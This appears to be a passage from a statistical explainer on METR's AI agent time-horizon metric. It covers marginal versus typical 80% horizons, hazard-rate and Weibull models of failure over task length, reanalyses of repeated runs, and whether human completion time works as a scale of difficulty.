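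For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. For the strongest agents at the time, the marginal 80% horizon was about six minutes. Moss admitted that this sounded short, given how often AI systems complete longer tasks in one attempt. He found it believable because an agent rarely gets the context and the user's exact intentions right on the first try.

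Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, objected in the comments to Moss's description of METR's curve. Neither disputed that difficulty varies, and Barry agreed that the marginal rate is the right one for an 80% horizon.

Kwa pointed out that METR never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so it cannot find the typical rate. It fits the curve to the runs on all the tasks. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of the one-hour tasks and 65% on the other half, the data pull the curve towards the marginal rate of 80% at one hour.

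Barry put the point more generally. A model with a term for residual difficulty gives the marginal success rate only after averaging over that term. A model without the term doesn't need this step, because the variation in difficulty has already made its fitted curve shallower.

Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's approach as giving the typical rate, but doubted that a fit could capture the marginal rate without explicitly averaging over the residuals. Statistical theory supports Barry's view on this point. Pavlou and colleagues explain that an ordinary logistic regression that ignores the grouping of the data converges on the marginal curve as the data grow, provided that this curve is itself logistic.

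They simulated about 32,500 patients in 100 treatment centres, where a patient's chance of an outcome depended partly on the centre. They then fitted models to patients from 20 centres and predicted outcomes in the other 80. Here a centre corresponds to a task and a patient to a run. When the centres differed most, predictions for an average centre, which correspond to the typical rate, were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.79. A slope of 1 is perfect, and a lower slope means the predicted log-odds are too spread out. Averaging over centres gave a slope of 0.98, and an ordinary regression that ignored centres gave 0.96.

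METR's curve still only approximates the marginal rate. In a note for METR on the limits of time horizons, Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately, and an agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

If METR's curve gives the marginal rate, the flattening formula can be inverted to find the typical rate. The example agent from the first section has a horizon of two hours, a slope of 0.8 and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. With a spread in difficulty as large as Moss's, a marginal slope of 0.8 corresponds to a typical slope of about 1.17. The agent's typical 80% horizon would then be about 37 minutes, and METR's figure of 21 minutes would be well below it, as a marginal figure should be.

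### Other estimates of the marginal 80% horizon

Averaging an agent's results on tasks of similar length is another way to estimate the marginal rate, and it needs no model of difficulty. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not rise with human time. This gave Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. For what appeared to be the same agent, Kwa gave METR's figure as 42 minutes and read values of about 110 minutes (typical) and five minutes (marginal) from Moss's results.

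In a later analysis for METR (2026), Barry tried other curves, including splines and moving averages. For recent agents, the reasonable alternatives raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One reason is that agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes METR's logistic curve too shallow and its 80% horizon too short.

Barry had also built a Bayesian model like Moss's and averaged over residual difficulty in the same way. For recent agents, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Barry attributed part of the increase to data selection, since the 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

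In a third comparison, Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by the marginal rate. They average over two kinds of residual, one for the task and one for its family, as if an agent were facing a new task from a new family. For the strongest agents, their marginal curve nearly coincides with a plain logistic curve with the same slope for all agents. Explicit averaging therefore need not produce horizons far shorter than METR's.

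All of these estimates are higher than Moss's. They use much the same data, so they are not independent measurements, but they show that accounting for differences in difficulty does not necessarily produce a marginal 80% horizon of five or six minutes.

### Why Moss's marginal horizons are so short

Barry guessed that the human times were the cause. METR has no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 and uses expert estimates instead. An ordinary two-hour task looks unusually hard for its length if its estimate is 30 minutes. Moss used a single spread for all tasks, so these errors count as residual difficulty. Barry treated tasks with measured and estimated times separately and defined the horizon on the measured ones only.

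The errors are large, with 80% of estimates in Barry's analysis for METR falling within a factor of four of the true human time. Errors of that size would account for nearly half of the variance in residual difficulty that Moss found, but only for tasks with estimated times. Removing them would reduce the spread over the whole suite from a factor of 4.7 to about 4.2. Tomas Korenblit later added an error term for human times to Moss's model and found that assuming larger errors in the estimates did not change the results much.

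Another problem with this explanation is that METR's own fit uses the same estimated times, so the errors flatten its curve too. Kwa therefore expected the true marginal 80% horizon to be longer than METR's figure, though shorter than the typical one. Noisy times can explain why Barry's horizons are longer than METR's, but not, by themselves, why Moss's are so much shorter.

Estimated times may matter more when combined with a single spread for tasks of all lengths. Most tasks of eight hours or more have only estimated times, so their residuals contain more error. A single spread also applies that error to tasks of a few minutes, where most times are measured and where Moss's 80% horizon lies. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with human time, which may partly explain why their result is closer to METR's.

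Even so, the spread that Moss reports is too small to produce the gap, which Moss attributed to the spread alone. If luck played no part, an agent would always solve tasks below a certain difficulty and never solve harder ones. Its typical 80% horizon would then equal its 50% horizon. Its marginal 80% horizon would be the length at which 80% of tasks are easy enough, which is 0.84 standard deviations below the 50% horizon. One standard deviation is a factor of 4.7 in human time, so the typical and marginal 80% horizons would differ by a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7. Luck brings the two closer together, so a factor of 3.7 is the largest gap that normally distributed residuals of this size can create if all tasks have the same slope.

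Moss's typical and marginal horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26. The ones Kwa read off for Claude Opus 4.5, 110 minutes and five minutes, differ by a factor of 22. A factor of 3.7 would instead give Opus 4.5 a marginal horizon of 30 minutes, which is much closer to METR's 42 minutes than to Kwa's five.

Differences in slope could account for the rest of the gap. Moss's model gives each task its own slope, and on a task with a very shallow slope, an agent is far from certain to succeed even if the task is easy for it. With a slope of 0.2, for example, an agent succeeds only 69% of the time on a task four units below its ability. Enough tasks like that would keep the average success rate below 80% except at very short human times. Barry noted that a model with task-specific slopes must also average over those slopes, but the discussion did not establish how much of the gap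 they cause.

Moss acknowledged that the post treats human times as exact and expected a smaller gap if they were modelled properly. Moss also thought that, with only one average time per task, the result would depend heavily on the prior assumptions, as 80% horizons do in general. The post's summary still contains the tenfold claim, and Zhao cites the post as showing that variation in difficulty moves the 80% horizon by about an order of magnitude. That figure fairly describes the distance between the two curves in Moss's model, but there is little support for using it to correct METR's published horizons.

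### Which rate to use

The marginal rate applies to a new task when only its human completion time is known. It also predicts the total number of successes in a large batch of such tasks. The typical rate applies when there is reason to think a task is of ordinary difficulty for its length, for example because an engineer has reviewed it and found nothing unusual.

If other agents have already tried the task, their results are better evidence of its difficulty than either rate. Pavlou and colleagues make the same distinction for patients. A prediction for a patient at a new hospital has to average over hospitals, but if the hospital is already in the data, the prediction should use what is known about it.

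An agent's chance of success can differ greatly between tasks that take humans the same time. The agent in the worked example, with a horizon of four hours, succeeds at 78% of random one-hour tasks and has an 88% chance at one of average difficulty. Its chance falls to 50% if the task is one standard deviation harder than average, as estimated from other agents' results, and rises to 98% if it is one standard deviation easier.

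A "random task" in METR's data also means one drawn from tasks like those in METR's suite. If a company's one-hour jobs were all variations on the same ordinary task, they would vary less in difficulty, and its agents' average success rate would be closer to the rate on a job of typical difficulty.

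## Why success falls as tasks get longer

The example agent from the first section succeeds at 64% of one-hour tasks but only 25% of eight-hour tasks. The agent may risk making a mistake it cannot recover from throughout its work, so longer tasks give it more chances to fail. Or the long tasks in a suite may be harder, so that the agent has little chance at many of them from the start.

If agents fail at a steady rate, it helps to split an eight-hour job into eight pieces and check each one, because a mistake then ruins only one piece. But if the job contains something the agent cannot do, splitting it only shows where the agent gets stuck.

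### Hazard rates and half-lives

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, gives the first explanation a precise form. Let S(t) be the chance that an agent gets through t minutes of a task without failing, with t measured in human time and not in the agent's own running time. The hazard rate is the rate of failure at that point among runs that have got that far:

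λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t)

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length t, S(t) = e^(−λt), like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. The half-life, h = ln 2/λ, is the increase in task length that halves the success rate, and it equals the 50% horizon. A half-life of two hours means a hazard of about 0.58% per minute.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) treats a task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and proposes that the chance of METR's agents getting through a stretch of work depends only on its length. A 60-minute task would then be as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

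The proposal has one parameter per agent, where METR's curve has two. Unlike METR's curve, it predicts that the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The exponential curve fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse. Ord made no formal comparison and called the evidence suggestive.

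Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the same idea on 50 problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. They measured each problem's length by the times of its five fastest human solvers. They then grouped the problems into bins, and an exponential curve explained a median of 92% of the variation between bins, which they call moderate support. But grouping averages out the differences between problems, so a good fit to the averages does not show that any single problem has a constant hazard.

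### Fits with a declining hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. Each doubling of t multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. The hazard rises with t if κ is above 1, as with a machine that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1.

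Hamilton's estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 for AI systems, compared with 0.37 for the people who had attempted METR's tasks. Ord was persuaded to abandon the half-life because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI system. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, as he pointed out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer systems had lower hazards throughout, but κ had hardly changed over the years.

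The table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve are close over this range, though Ord reports that METR's fits slightly better. They differ mainly on very short and very long tasks. If METR's curve is treated as a survival curve, its hazard also falls whenever its slope is 1 or less, so the falling hazard does not depend on choosing the Weibull form.

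If hazards declined during a task, an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But Ord inferred this decline from success rates on different tasks. The agents that succeeded at one-hour tasks did not continue the same tasks for another hour.

### Mixtures that imitate a declining hazard

Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half of the tasks of each length have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of eight hours. The agent succeeds at 71% of one-hour tasks, the average of 50% and 92%. It succeeds at 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard that gave 71% success at one hour, the agent would succeed at only 6% of eight-hour tasks.

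The agent's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't fall as it works on a task. Reading these averages as a survival curve would wrongly suggest that it falls, from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the eighth. The apparent hazard falls towards 8% per hour, the rate for the easier kind of task, because almost all of the agent's successes at long tasks are on that kind.

Vaupel and Yashin described this effect in death rates in 1985. A population's death rate can fall with age even if each person's risk is constant, because the people at higher risk die first. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain why mortality falls during childhood. In a 2025 footnote, Ord raised the possibility that the effect applies to AI agents, since some tasks may be easier per minute than others. The 2026 post does not return to this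 possibility. METR's tasks do differ in this way, as the large residual difficulties in the previous section show.

Zhao worked out exactly what the curve can rule out. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of success at a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

The shape k describes how the hazard changes within a task (it is not the number of runs, as in pass^k). Z, which survival analysts call frailty, multiplies the hazard by a constant amount throughout a task and differs between tasks. The model assumes that Z has the same distribution at every task length, so the success curve S(t) is the average of p over that distribution.

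Zhao proves that METR's curve with slope β can arise from any k greater than or equal to β, and from no smaller k. The case k = β is easy to check. Let s equal the horizon h, and let Z have an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average of e^(−Zu) over that distribution is 1/(1 + u). Putting u = (t/h)^β gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

which is METR's formula written another way. With a larger k, success at each individual task falls more steeply, and the tasks have to differ more from one another for the average to have the same slope. A k smaller than β is impossible because averaging over tasks can flatten a curve but not steepen it.

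A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise during a task. The same holds for Weibull curves, so Hamilton's κ of about 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, and a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which looks like an even steeper decline in hazard than Hamilton found.

A slope above 1 would be more informative, because it would imply that k is also above 1. The slope is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

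### How repeated runs help

Suppose an agent attempts the same task twice, and the two runs are independent once the task is fixed. The chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The second step moves the factor 2 inside the power. The result is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task with the same Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging both sides over Z gives the chance of two successes at tasks of length t, which is pass^2 for that length:

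m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

On a logarithmic time axis, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted sideways by 1/k doublings.

With a constant hazard, doing a two-hour task twice is exactly as risky as doing one four-hour task, so the shift is one doubling. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of a four-hour task is riskier than the first. Doing a two-hour task twice is then safer than doing one four-hour task, and the shift is less than one doubling. If the hazard falls, the shift is more than one doubling.

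For METR's curve at the 50% horizon, the formula becomes m₂(h) = 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)). With a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8, it gives the following results.

| Shape k | Hazard during a task | Two runs at a two-hour task are as risky as one run at | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 4 h 45 min | 0.33 |
| 1 | constant | 4 h | 0.36 |
| 2 | rises | 2 h 50 min | 0.43 |

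All three agents have the same success curve. For comparison, the chance is 0.5 for agent A and 0.25 for agent B from the second section, which has an even chance at every task.

Closer agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because the slope of the curve is fixed. A larger k requires larger differences between tasks to produce that slope, and those larger differences make repeated runs agree more often.

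METR's GPT-5 example implied a correlation between runs of about 0.67, which makes the chance of two successes about 0.42. With a slope of 0.8, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6. The four-run horizons give about the same k. In this model, the ordinary horizon is 4^(1/k) times the four-run horizon, and Zhao notes that the average ratios in METR's data put 1/k at 0.61 and 0.63.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

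Zhao estimated the shift for each AI system in both of METR's public data sets. Version 1.0 contains 41,629 runs and version 1.1 contains 24,008. They share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so version 1.1 is not an independent check on version 1.0. Zhao used tasks with at least two runs and kept the AI systems that had at least 60 such tasks, which left 33 systems in version 1.0 and 20 in version 1.1.

To estimate 1/k, Zhao fitted a logistic curve to the single-run success rates, then slid it sideways until it matched the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. The distance the curve moved is the estimate. Resampling the task families 1,000 times gave a 95% interval for each system's 1/k. An interval entirely above 1 would indicate a declining hazard, and one entirely below 1 a rising hazard.

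No interval lay entirely above 1. Zhao tried many variants of the analysis, such as leaving out the shortest tasks or weighting all tasks equally. These variants produced 626 intervals across the two data sets, and none showed a declining hazard. Zhao points out that failing to detect a decline does not prove that there is none.

For the strongest agents, the intervals often lay entirely below 1. Agreement within batches could be mistaken for a rising hazard, so Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. In version 1.0, all five agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes still had intervals below 1.

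| Agent (version 1.0) | Estimated 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20–0.76 |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17–0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12–0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03–0.61 |

For o3 and GPT-5, the slope of the success curve is itself evidence for the same conclusion, with estimates of 1.07 and 1.11. The other three models have slopes below 1, so the evidence for them comes from the repeated runs.

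The results for version 1.1 are less clear. With all pairs of runs, nine of the ten frontier agents had intervals below 1. Only five had enough pairs from different batches, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao restricted the analysis to tasks with measured human times, none of the ten agents had an interval below 1. The same was true of the six agents that could be analysed using only tasks with estimated times.

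Some of this loss was to be expected because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median of 1/k across all eligible systems was 0.66 for the full set of tasks, 0.78 for those with measured times and 0.98 for those with estimated times. The last figure is very close to 1, the value for a constant hazard, but it covers only 13 systems instead of 20.

Both subsets gave higher medians than the full set. One possible reason is that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If tasks with estimated times have a different success curve from the rest, the mix of the two changes with task length and shifts the pooled curves for reasons unrelated to hazards. Errors in the human times are another possible reason, and Zhao could not determine which was responsible. In version 1.0, the intervals for three of the five frontier agents stayed below 1 on tasks with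 measured times. The comparison of different batches gives the strongest result, but Zhao did not repeat it for those tasks alone.

### What the reanalysis assumes

The estimate requires runs on the same task to be independent. If something other than the task makes their outcomes agree, the estimated shift is too small and the hazard seems to rise. In version 1.0, a leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the agent, would be enough to make the frontier estimates match a constant hazard. In version 1.1, the range is 0.26 to 0.65. Comparing runs from different batches removes correlation within a batch, but not correlation that all batches share.

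The estimate also relies on METR's logistic curve having the right shape. When Zhao replaced it with a curve that only had to fall with task length, every interval included 1, and the results were too imprecise to support a conclusion. The estimate does not need the Weibull form, because Zhao proves that the shift is at least one doubling for any hazard whose average up to time t never rises with t.

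The spread of difficulty must be the same at every task length. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but the typical hazard per minute rises by 50% with each doubling of human time. The estimate of k is then about 1.6. The second explanation at the start of this section, that longer tasks are harder, can therefore produce the same estimate as a hazard that rises within tasks.

To interpret k as describing what happens during a task, we also have to assume that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. METR's suite gives little reason to think so. Picking the file most likely to hold a password takes a few seconds, but it is not the first step of an eight-hour research engineering problem. No task in the data appears at two lengths, so we can't use the data to test this assumption.

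Zhao concludes that the data are consistent with either a hazard that rises during a task or tasks whose difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need to complete them. There is less support for a declining hazard, because the success curve cannot establish a decline and the repeated runs show no sign of one.

### Experiments that change the length of a task

Zhao proposes cutting one long task off at several points and running agents repeatedly at each length. For a task that takes a human four hours, for example, an evaluator could also score the state the task should be in after one and two hours of human work. The success rates would then give the hazard within the task directly. Planting errors partway through would show whether earlier mistakes cause later ones and how often agents recover.

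The closest existing experiment is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of work with web services built from sequences of up to 20 subtasks. The researchers cut each sequence at every length and also tested the subtasks separately. Across 19 AI systems, the average success rate on single subtasks was 93%. If subtasks failed independently at the rates measured in the separate tests, 41% of runs of the 20-subtask sequences would succeed. The observed figure was 74%, excluding sequences that no system ever passed.

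That is far better than a constant hazard per subtask would predict. One reason is that the scoring checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on, so an agent can skip or botch some subtasks and still pass. Wan and colleagues also suggest that agents that cope with the early subtasks in a sequence tend to cope with the later ones. Failures were concentrated in particular tasks. In 169 failed runs on the longest chains, the agent did all the work correctly but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of these came from just two of the nine sequences.

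Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested AI systems on an artificial task made of many simple steps. Each system received a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

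One experiment investigated why success falls as tasks get longer by editing the record of a system's earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller systems still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while the largest remained nearly perfect. When the record contained errors, even the largest systems made more mistakes. Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 systems that reasoned before answering.

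The decline that occurs even when every earlier step was correct is a rising hazard in the sense used here. The effect of earlier errors is different, because the hazard describes only runs that have not yet failed. That effect matters for tasks in which an agent can make a mistake and still recover.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine AI systems, mostly small or older ones. A constant hazard per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of system and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Since the agents rarely recovered from an error, much of that fall could come from runs that had already gone wrong.

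Some of Mittal's results do suggest a rising hazard. In one task, agents had to follow a chain of hidden links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with four links, 87% of runs with eight and 13% of runs with 16. If the hazard were constant, a success rate of 87% at eight links would fall to only 76% at 16.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard directly. The AI system Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one per step, and Serval scored three parts of each answer separately. The system never lost count of the records, and its rate of copying and adding errors stayed roughly constant. But its hazard of failing to recognise records it had seen before rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

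Part of that rise came from the design of the test. Records that repeated after 150 or 300 steps were harder to recognise, and they could appear only late in a run. When the gap was 40 steps or less, the system missed no more repeats late in the run than early on, but it mistook new records for old ones much more often. Later steps were therefore harder even in this test, so it is difficult to say how much of the rise came from the length of the run itself.

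These experiments measure length in steps rather than human time, so their hazards do not carry over directly to METR's curve. Estimating hazards in human time would require building realistic tasks at several lengths and timing people on each version. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to lengthen a task. One inserts required steps, such as permission checks when changing files, and the other joins several independent tasks into one. Both methods can change the difficulty along with the length, because an inserted step may be harder than the steps around it and joined tasks need extra coordination. Cutting a long task short leaves its opening unchanged, but each shortened version needs its own scoring and human times.

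## Human time as a scale of difficulty

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so an advance from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Treating the two as equal gains in capability requires two assumptions, which Nguyen and Fithian examined in October 2026. The first, which they call predictiveness, is that longer tasks are harder for agents. The second, which they call comparability, is that multiplying the human time by ten adds the same amount of difficulty at every length.

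Video length, used in place of human time, is a poor predictor of success on questions about videos. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its score would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A barely more capable system, scoring about three percentage points higher at every length, would have roughly twice the time horizon.

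Comparability can fail even when longer tasks are harder overall. Suppose that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for agents than three-minute tasks, so that the log-odds of success are 0.4 lower, and that five-hour tasks lower them by a further 2.4. Three agents with horizons of three minutes, 30 minutes and five hours would then have these success rates:

| Agent's horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
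|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 50% | 8% |
| 5 hours | 94% | 92% | 50% |

Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 raises these success rates by at most 10 percentage points, while increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours raises them by 34 to 42 points. Yet the two horizon increases look identical on METR's plot.

### Letting the curve bend

METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replace the logarithm with a function f of human time and estimate the shape of f from the runs of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of version 1.1.

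Their baseline is a variant of METR's fit in which all agents share one slope:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the agent's ability, β is the common slope, and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). They chose this baseline because it predicts unseen tasks better than METR's standard fit, as Barry had already found for METR.

Model 1 changes only the conversion from time to difficulty:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

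The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can level off but never fall. All 26 agents share it, so all their results determine its shape. Barry had also tried monotone splines, but he fitted a separate one to each agent, and they did no better than the shared-slope line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the splines were fitted separately.

Model 1 still gives every task of the same length the same difficulty. Model 2 is a full item response model, in which each task has its own difficulty θ:

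θ = f(log₂ t) + ξ + ε

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

The term ξ is common to all tasks in a family, and ε is each task's residual difficulty. Both follow normal distributions centred on zero, and their spreads may vary with human time. If agents find one crossword task unexpectedly hard, ξ raises the predicted difficulty of the other crosswords too. Because ξ captures this shared difficulty, METR's 1/√n weights are unnecessary in the fit. Model 2 also includes the beta-binomial term for correlated runs described earlier.

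The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the difficulties and abilities from the agents' results, using the current f, and re-estimating f from those difficulties and abilities. A task's final difficulty therefore combines the results of every agent that attempted it with the difficulty expected from its human time.

### From abilities back to horizons

Model 2 predicts success from difficulty, but a horizon is a human time. To derive horizons from the model, Nguyen and Fithian consider a new task of human time t from a new family. Its difficulty is normally distributed around f(log₂ t), with a variance equal to the sum of the variances of ξ and ε. Averaging the agent's success rate over this distribution gives the marginal success rate at t. This rate falls as t increases, and the 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which it equals 50% and 80%.

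The spread in difficulty does not change the 50% point, so the 50% horizon is the time t at which f(log₂ t) = α/β. Model 2's 50% horizons can therefore differ from the baseline's only because the estimates of α/β differ or because f is curved.

Reading a horizon off the curve magnifies errors wherever f is nearly flat. In the invented example above, an error of 0.2 in an agent's ability, on the log-odds scale, would change the horizon by a factor of 1.2 if the horizon is between 30 minutes and five hours, but by a factor of 3.2 if it is between three and 30 minutes.

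### The test on held-out task families

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks that had not been used to fit them, so that extra flexibility alone could not produce a better score. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test group. They kept each family in a single group so that a model could not do well on a task merely because it had been fitted to a near copy.

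They used four scores. The log score and the Brier score both measure how far the predicted success rates are from the outcomes, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. The other two scores test the 80% and 50% horizons. For the 80% horizon, each failure at a task shorter than the horizon adds 0.8 points and each success at a longer one adds 0.2. The total is lowest, on average, when the horizon is at the task length where the agent's true success rate is 80%. For the 50% horizon, both kinds of error add 0.5. They computed each score with three weightings, counting all tasks equally, counting all task families equally, or using METR's compromise between the two, for a total of 12 measures.

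Both models beat the baseline on all 12 measures, and the baseline beats METR's standard fit on 11. The measures overlap heavily because they all score the same predictions against the same runs, so these results are much weaker evidence than 12 independent confirmations would be.

There is only weak evidence that the new curve is better for any individual agent, because most of the intervals for the improvement include zero. The advantage becomes visible when the results are pooled, and most of it comes from agents of intermediate ability.

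### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In both models, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, while the curve of difficulty against human time is close to a straight line elsewhere. For the agents in the data, a half-hour task is typically only slightly harder than one that takes a person a few minutes. Advancing from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours.

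Nguyen and Fithian judge predictiveness by comparing the curve with a reference line that rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. This is the slope expected if human time explained exactly half of the variance in difficulty. METR's suite meets that standard overall but not in the flat stretch, where human time poorly predicts which tasks agents will solve. This local failure also breaks comparability, because a tenfold increase in human time corresponds to a small increase in difficulty there and a large one elsewhere.

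Their second diagnostic plot shows the same thing by tracing the predicted success rate of AI systems, in order of release, at seven fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the lines are far apart, human time separates easy tasks from hard ones, but the lines for four and 15 minutes nearly overlap.

The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. The stretch does not fall at the boundary between METR's SWAA tasks, which end at 30 seconds, and its HCAST tasks, which begin at one minute. Errors in the human times would tend to flatten the whole curve, so they could explain the stretch only if they were unusually large in this range. A few odd task families are also an unlikely explanation, because a curve fitted to some families predicted the results on others better than a straight line did.

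Horizons change most for six AI systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons METR puts at between two and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For GPT-4o, the curve from Model 2 follows the observed success rates more closely than the baseline curve, which does not flatten where those rates do. The three fitted curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, so the reanalysis mainly changes estimates of how large the advances of 2023 and 2024 were and has little effect on estimates of what the best agents in the data can do.

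### Horizons as ability scores

Model 2 also assigns each agent an ability α, which needs no conversion into time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these abilities into minutes with the formula 2^(u + vα), choosing the constants u and v to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost exact, with an R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale. METR's horizons were visibly closer to these rescaled abilities than to Model 2's own horizons.

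A high R² is easier to reach when the values span a wide range, as horizons from seconds to many hours do. Even so, an R² of 0.996 would leave a typical error of only about 14% if the horizons had a standard deviation of three doublings.

Nguyen and Fithian infer that METR's method may be measuring ability in the sense of the Rasch model but reporting it as a length of time. An agent's estimated ability, α, depends on its results on all 228 tasks, and the flat stretch covers only part of the range, so a straight line still gives roughly the right α. The error comes from using the line to convert that ability into minutes.

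The Rasch model supports the same conclusion. The number of successes determines the ability estimate, so changing the curve's shape changes the number of minutes attached to a score, but not which agent has the higher score. METR's standard fit and Model 2 depart somewhat from the plain Rasch model, so the argument holds only approximately for them.

METR's published figure for an agent of the GPT-4 era is therefore good for comparing that agent with others, but less reliable for identifying which tasks it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f is really nonlinear, we should not call METR's figure a time horizon, although it may still be a useful measure of ability.

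### Other kinds of work

Nguyen and Fithian call the general method "capability anchoring" because it ties an abstract ability score to an outside quantity that people understand. Human time is one possible anchor, and it may suit some kinds of work better than others.

In July 2025, METR tried to compute horizons for nine existing benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving. Where it could estimate slopes, it excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the AI systems had a slope below 0.25, because the relation between task length and success was then too weak. A slope of 0.25 means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. The average slope on METR's own suite was about 0.6, which multiplies them by 1.8. An agent with a slope of 0.25 would have a 50% horizon 47 times as long as its 80% horizon.

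The relation was strong on LiveCodeBench, which consists of competitive programming problems, and too weak on the video benchmark Video-MME. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, it seemed strong for GPT-4 Turbo and weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR found that as scores on GPQA Diamond approached the maximum, the best systems did hardly any worse on long questions than on short ones, and suggested an item response analysis to check whether faulty answer keys were the cause. The example shows that human time can predict difficulty well for one generation of AI systems and badly for the next.

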